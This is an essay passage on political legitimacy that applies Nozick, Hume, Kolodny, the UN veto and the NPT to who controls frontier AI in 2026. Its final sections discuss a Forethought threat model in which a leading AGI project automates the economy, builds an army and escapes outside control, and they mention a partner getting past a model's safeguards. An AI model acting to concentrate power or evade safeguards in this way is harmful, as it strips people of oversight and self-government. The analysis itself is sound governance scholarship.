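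On this view, authority can't pass from one holder to the next as a house can. A can sell C the right to a house without B's permission, but if A rules B and sells that position to C, C gains no authority over B, because B hasn't agreed to it. Nozick's theory has the same consequence. As Simmons reads him, a state's special right to punish comes from the people who have accepted its protection, so a minimal state imposed by force would lack that right even if it protected everyone well. The owners of the machines therefore can't use Nozick's defence of their right to their factories to justify power over citizens.

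Consent is a very demanding standard, since hardly anyone has consented to the state they live in. Kant thought consent was unnecessary. In his view, nobody's rights are secure without common laws, so everyone has a duty to live under them, and a neighbour who refuses is a threat. Simmons answers that one peaceful holdout hardly threatens a secure society, and that a duty to join some state wouldn't determine which state to join. His answer works well for a hermit, but less well for somebody who is building a dangerous AI system and refuses all inspection. Even in Simmons's view, nobody may harm others, so a state could have good grounds for stopping the developer without having a general right to their obedience.

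Niko Kolodny's *The Pecking Order* (2023) defends democracy without relying on consent. Kolodny argues that people have claims against being anyone's inferior, and that neither Nozick's appeal to freedom nor Rawls's appeal to fair shares can explain these claims. Suppose a kind and competent man owns a town, taxes it lightly and lets everybody live as they like. The residents may be as free and as rich as they would be in a democracy. They can still complain that he has power over them and they have no say in how he uses it, and the fact that he bought the town doesn't answer that complaint.

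An elected mayor also has more power than other residents, but the residents have an equal say in choosing and removing her. Equality can't be the whole case for voting, because deciding by coin toss would also give everyone the same influence. But equality does explain why a large payment to the residents might settle a dispute about the town's wealth and still leave their complaint about its government unresolved.

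### Hume on governments that began by force

Hume, in *Of the Original Contract*, thought the demand for consent had little to do with how people live. Almost every government, he wrote, began in conquest or usurpation. He pointed out that a majority of seven hundred men decided the English revolution of 1688, which his contemporaries celebrated as the people's choice, for nearly ten million. Some philosophers said that people consent to a government by staying in the country. Hume replied that this was like saying a man consents to a captain's rule by staying on the ship, though he was carried aboard asleep and could leave only by leaping into the sea.

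At first, people obey a conqueror out of fear. After several generations, they obey his family because they think long possession has given it a title to rule. Hume thought they had good reason to obey, since society can't survive without government. He saw no point in basing this duty on a promise, because the duty to keep promises also rests on what society needs to survive.

Hume thought present possession should count for more as a claim to political power than as a claim to property, because revolutions cause so much disorder. He added that if we traced the ownership of any land or house back far enough, we would find fraud and injustice there too.

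This is a serious challenge to the idea that power is harder to defend than wealth, but it supports the claims of old governments much more than those of new ones. Hume imagines a usurper who has kept a country in perfect order for ten or twelve years, and denies that the people's silence amounts to consent. A company or agency that has controlled advanced AI for two or three years could hardly have a better claim to consent. The danger of revolution is also a reason not to overthrow a government, but it doesn't justify letting one avoid elections.

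Acceptance is weak evidence of a right to rule. Simmons objects that if people's belief in a government were enough to make it legitimate, the government could create its own legitimacy by indoctrinating them. Hume adds that a usurper can rule a hundred times as many people as support him by stopping his enemies from meeting and counting one another. Even his soldiers may want him gone, but none of them knows what the others think. A usurper with reliable robots would not have to worry about soldiers discovering that others also want him gone, and could wait for people to get used to him.

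### The case for keeping existing states in charge

Even someone who doubts that any state is legitimate may want existing states to stay strong through the AI transition. Agreements between rival powers to share the gains and Bostrom's Open Global Investment both need governments that can carry them out. No other institution can tax a large company, inspect its data centres and send police if it refuses. If governments lost this ability, power might pass to the unelected people who controlled the strongest AI systems.

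In Simmons's terms, this argument justifies having states but doesn't make any particular state legitimate. It is a much stronger reason to keep the courts, legislatures and elections that let people restrain both companies and officials than to keep particular people in office. It doesn't support a president who uses AI to ignore those institutions, since he would then be the unelected person in control of the strongest systems.

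Institutions can also protect existing power too much. Powerful states may refuse to join an institution unless it guarantees their position, and the guarantee may last long after circumstances change. This has happened at least twice since 1945.

### The Security Council veto

The Charter of the United Nations (1945) gives five countries permanent seats on the Security Council: the United States, the Soviet Union (whose seat Russia took over in 1991), Britain, France and China. Each of them can block any Council decision that isn't procedural. Amending the Charter takes two thirds of the UN's members, including all five, so Britain alone could stop the other 192 members from abolishing the veto. One defence of unanimity rules, that everyone has the same veto, doesn't apply here because 188 countries have none.

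The great powers argued that the veto was needed to secure their cooperation, since nobody could expect them to act on a serious matter because of a decision they had opposed. The League of Nations had failed without several major powers, because the United States never joined and Germany, Japan and Italy left. At the San Francisco conference, where delegates negotiated the UN Charter, the American senator Tom Connally tore up a copy of the draft to show smaller countries what rejecting the veto would mean.

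In return, those countries got a general ban on the use of force and a Council with the main responsibility for keeping the peace. The great powers also said that nobody should assume they would wilfully use the veto to obstruct the Council. The Charter provided for agreements in which members would make troops available to the Council, but members never concluded any.

Reform of the UN Security Council has succeeded only when it left the veto unchanged. In 1963 the General Assembly voted to enlarge the Council from 11 members to 15 by adding elected seats. France and the Soviet Union voted against the change, and Britain and the United States abstained, but all five permanent members ratified it within two years. In 2005 Brazil, Germany, India and Japan proposed six new permanent seats. The African Union insisted that new permanent members should also have vetoes, while countries such as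 Italy and Pakistan opposed giving permanent seats to their neighbours and rivals. The plan never came to a vote, so the existing permanent members were not the only obstacle. Since 2022 the General Assembly has held a debate after each veto, but it can't overrule the veto.

The arrangement of the UN Security Council has kept some legitimacy. No country has left the UN for good, and most governments accept that the Council may impose sanctions. But only four African countries were founding members of the UN, and Africa's 54 members still have no permanent seat on the Council. Britain and France hold two of the five permanent seats with less than 2 percent of the world's people, while India has more than a sixth and no permanent seat. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution condemning its invasion of Ukraine. In 2024 the UN's members promised to redress what they called a historical injustice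 against Africa.

The title of the UN Security Council's five permanent members has grown weaker with age, though Hume would lead us to expect it to grow stronger. In 1945 they defended their position by pointing to what they could do for peace, and that defence weakened as other countries became independent and powerful. The veto may still have helped to prevent a war between great powers, but it is hard to tell because nuclear weapons also deterred them.

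### Nuclear weapons and 1 January 1967

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which countries began signing in 1968, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five countries that qualify now also hold the permanent seats on the UN Security Council. A cutoff three years earlier would have excluded China, which first tested a bomb in October 1964, and India would have qualified if the cutoff had been in 1975, because it tested a device in May 1974.

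The justification was the danger of more countries getting nuclear weapons, not that those five countries deserved them. In 1963 President Kennedy had warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and each new nuclear power would raise everyone's risk of nuclear war. A treaty that required the existing powers to disarm first would have had no chance, so the negotiators accepted the existing division between countries that had the weapons and countries that didn't.

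The other countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and got three things in return. They could have civilian nuclear technology. The nuclear powers, like every other party, promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. And the treaty would run for only 25 years, after which a majority of its members would decide whether to extend it for good or for a limited time.

In 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely. In return, the nuclear powers agreed to complete a ban on nuclear tests by 1996. Negotiators finished the test ban treaty on time, but it has never come into force because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the 1980s to about 12,000, but the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February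 2026. Countries without nuclear weapons gave up their best opportunity to demand more when they agreed to the indefinite extension.

They have since tried to pressure the nuclear powers from outside the treaty. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a new treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but no country with such weapons has joined it. Each of the five nuclear-weapon states can also veto amendments to the old treaty.

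The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a better claim to consent than the Security Council, since its members can leave with three months' notice and a country that never joins isn't bound by it. About 190 countries have joined. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared, though alliances and the cost of the weapons also helped limit the number. But Locke thought consent binds people only while those in power keep to its terms. By that standard, the nuclear powers' position weakens while they neglect disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. In 2008 the main suppliers of nuclear technology exempted India from their trade restrictions, which suggested that a country could stay outside the treaty, build the bomb and eventually gain acceptance.

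### Who controls the release of AI models?

Both treaties at least make clear who has which powers, which is not clear for advanced AI in 2026. A few companies, mostly American, own the strongest models, and for years they decided for themselves when to release one. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework for testing new models before release. The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, had helped to keep the framework voluntary, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

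Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew the models from everyone within hours (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The government's side said that a trusted partner had got past Fable's safeguards in a way that could help someone build a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the partner had found only minor weaknesses that other public models could also find. The department lifted the controls at the end of June without explaining them (Zafar 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*).

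At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners on 26 June. It got approval for a wider release in July. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result a licensing system that Congress never explicitly authorised. The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. Adam Conner, who also wrote the think tank's article, noted on the legal website Lawfare in October that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

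| Date in 2026 | Who decided whether the public could use a new American model |
|---|---|
| 1 June | The company that made it |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department, for Anthropic's two newest models |
| 26 June | OpenAI, after the government asked it to limit the release |
| October | Unclear, because the framework was secret |

Somebody who wants to keep the status quo could mean any of these rows, and the law doesn't settle which. American export law covers technology that goes to foreigners, and this describes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, well. But customers never receive the weights. They send questions to the company's computers and get answers back, and Rozenshtein thinks it is far from clear that this counts as an export. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to such remote use, which suggests that many members thought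 existing law did not cover it.

An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that the existing rules count against the department. They treat a potential transfer of technology as no transfer. They also don't restrict giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program, although an expert could laboriously work out the source code from it. If the government tried to license the weights themselves, courts might have to decide whether publishing them is protected speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers that question unresolved.

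As with Virginia's cedar trees, the answer depends on whether the companies had a right to release their models or the public had a right not to face the danger. Buchanan would leave such a dispute to the state, but the state is a party to this one. A court or a legislature could decide instead, if it knew what the rules were.

Control over releases is also only part of the power at stake. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths Fables and Hard Truths About AI Governance* notes that the June order in theory still let American citizens use the models. The order therefore did not limit what Anthropic's American staff could do with them inside the company.

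Rejecting the government's claim would leave these decisions to executives whom the public can't vote out, while accepting it would give great power to one president. The Center for American Progress points out that under a secret framework, an administration could give only its own party access to a new model before an election. It still thinks the government may need to restrict some models temporarily, but wants the restrictions to be public and open to challenge in court, and perhaps for Congress to be able to overturn them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also proposed a government power to block dangerous models, with protections against political favouritism. Safeguards like these would not satisfy Simmons's demand for consent, but they would let the people affected examine the reasons for a decision and object to it.

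### An AI project with the power of a world government

The stakes would be much higher if one project pulled far ahead of the rest. A research note from Forethought describes how the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone planning it. The project's governing board would probably have the final say over what its AI systems obey. If those systems quickly designed much better ones, the project might soon be able to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army and stop anyone else from catching up. Nobody could then force it to give power back, though it could still choose to.

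How likely this is depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts, and whether the project needs outsiders to keep it going. Forethought says nobody knows these things yet. It thinks a private company is the least likely to end up in this position, because the company's government starts with far more force and can monitor the company or take it over. Other countries might restrain a government project by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment.

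Forethought would prefer, if feasible, that a group of democratic governments run the project rather than a company or a single state. It argues that company boards were never designed to govern people, and that several governments could resist if one of them turned authoritarian. It would not give every country a say, partly because the United States would probably refuse to give up so much power, and partly because it thinks including everyone would add less. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people increases the number of people with a say a hundred million times, while going from several hundred million to all eight billion increases it only about ten times.

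This is a reasonable way to measure how many different moral views a government would take into account. But if a coalition represents 800 million people, the last factor of ten covers the other 90 percent of humanity. Each of those people has the complaint Kolodny describes, and the great benefits Forethought wants to share with them would not answer it. Forethought also wants them to have credible assurances that the project will respect their countries' independence, but it is hard to see who could enforce those assurances against such a powerful project.

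Votes within the coalition would also be hard to allocate. If each country had one vote, about a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. If votes followed population, a country could seize control by creating huge numbers of digital citizens or by raising children with robots. Forethought therefore suggests fixed, weighted votes, but admits that they could become very unrepresentative over time. The Security Council became unrepresentative within only a few decades, through ordinary population growth and decolonisation. A commenter on the note objected to relying on any single project, because one failure could ruin everything, and pointed out that nobody has tested democracies at this task either.

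Forethought's main safeguard is to make the arrangement temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a set number of years. Its model is Intelsat, the organisation that countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The American member had about 61 percent of the votes at first. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, limited each member to 40 percent. But the United States still needed other countries to build ground stations and send their calls through the satellites. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also had a time limit, which its members gave up in exchange for promises that the nuclear powers have only partly kept. A project with superintelligent AI might need nothing from anyone else when the time came to renegotiate. The other members would be safer if they already had some control over the AI systems, such as the power to shut down data centres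 on their own territory.
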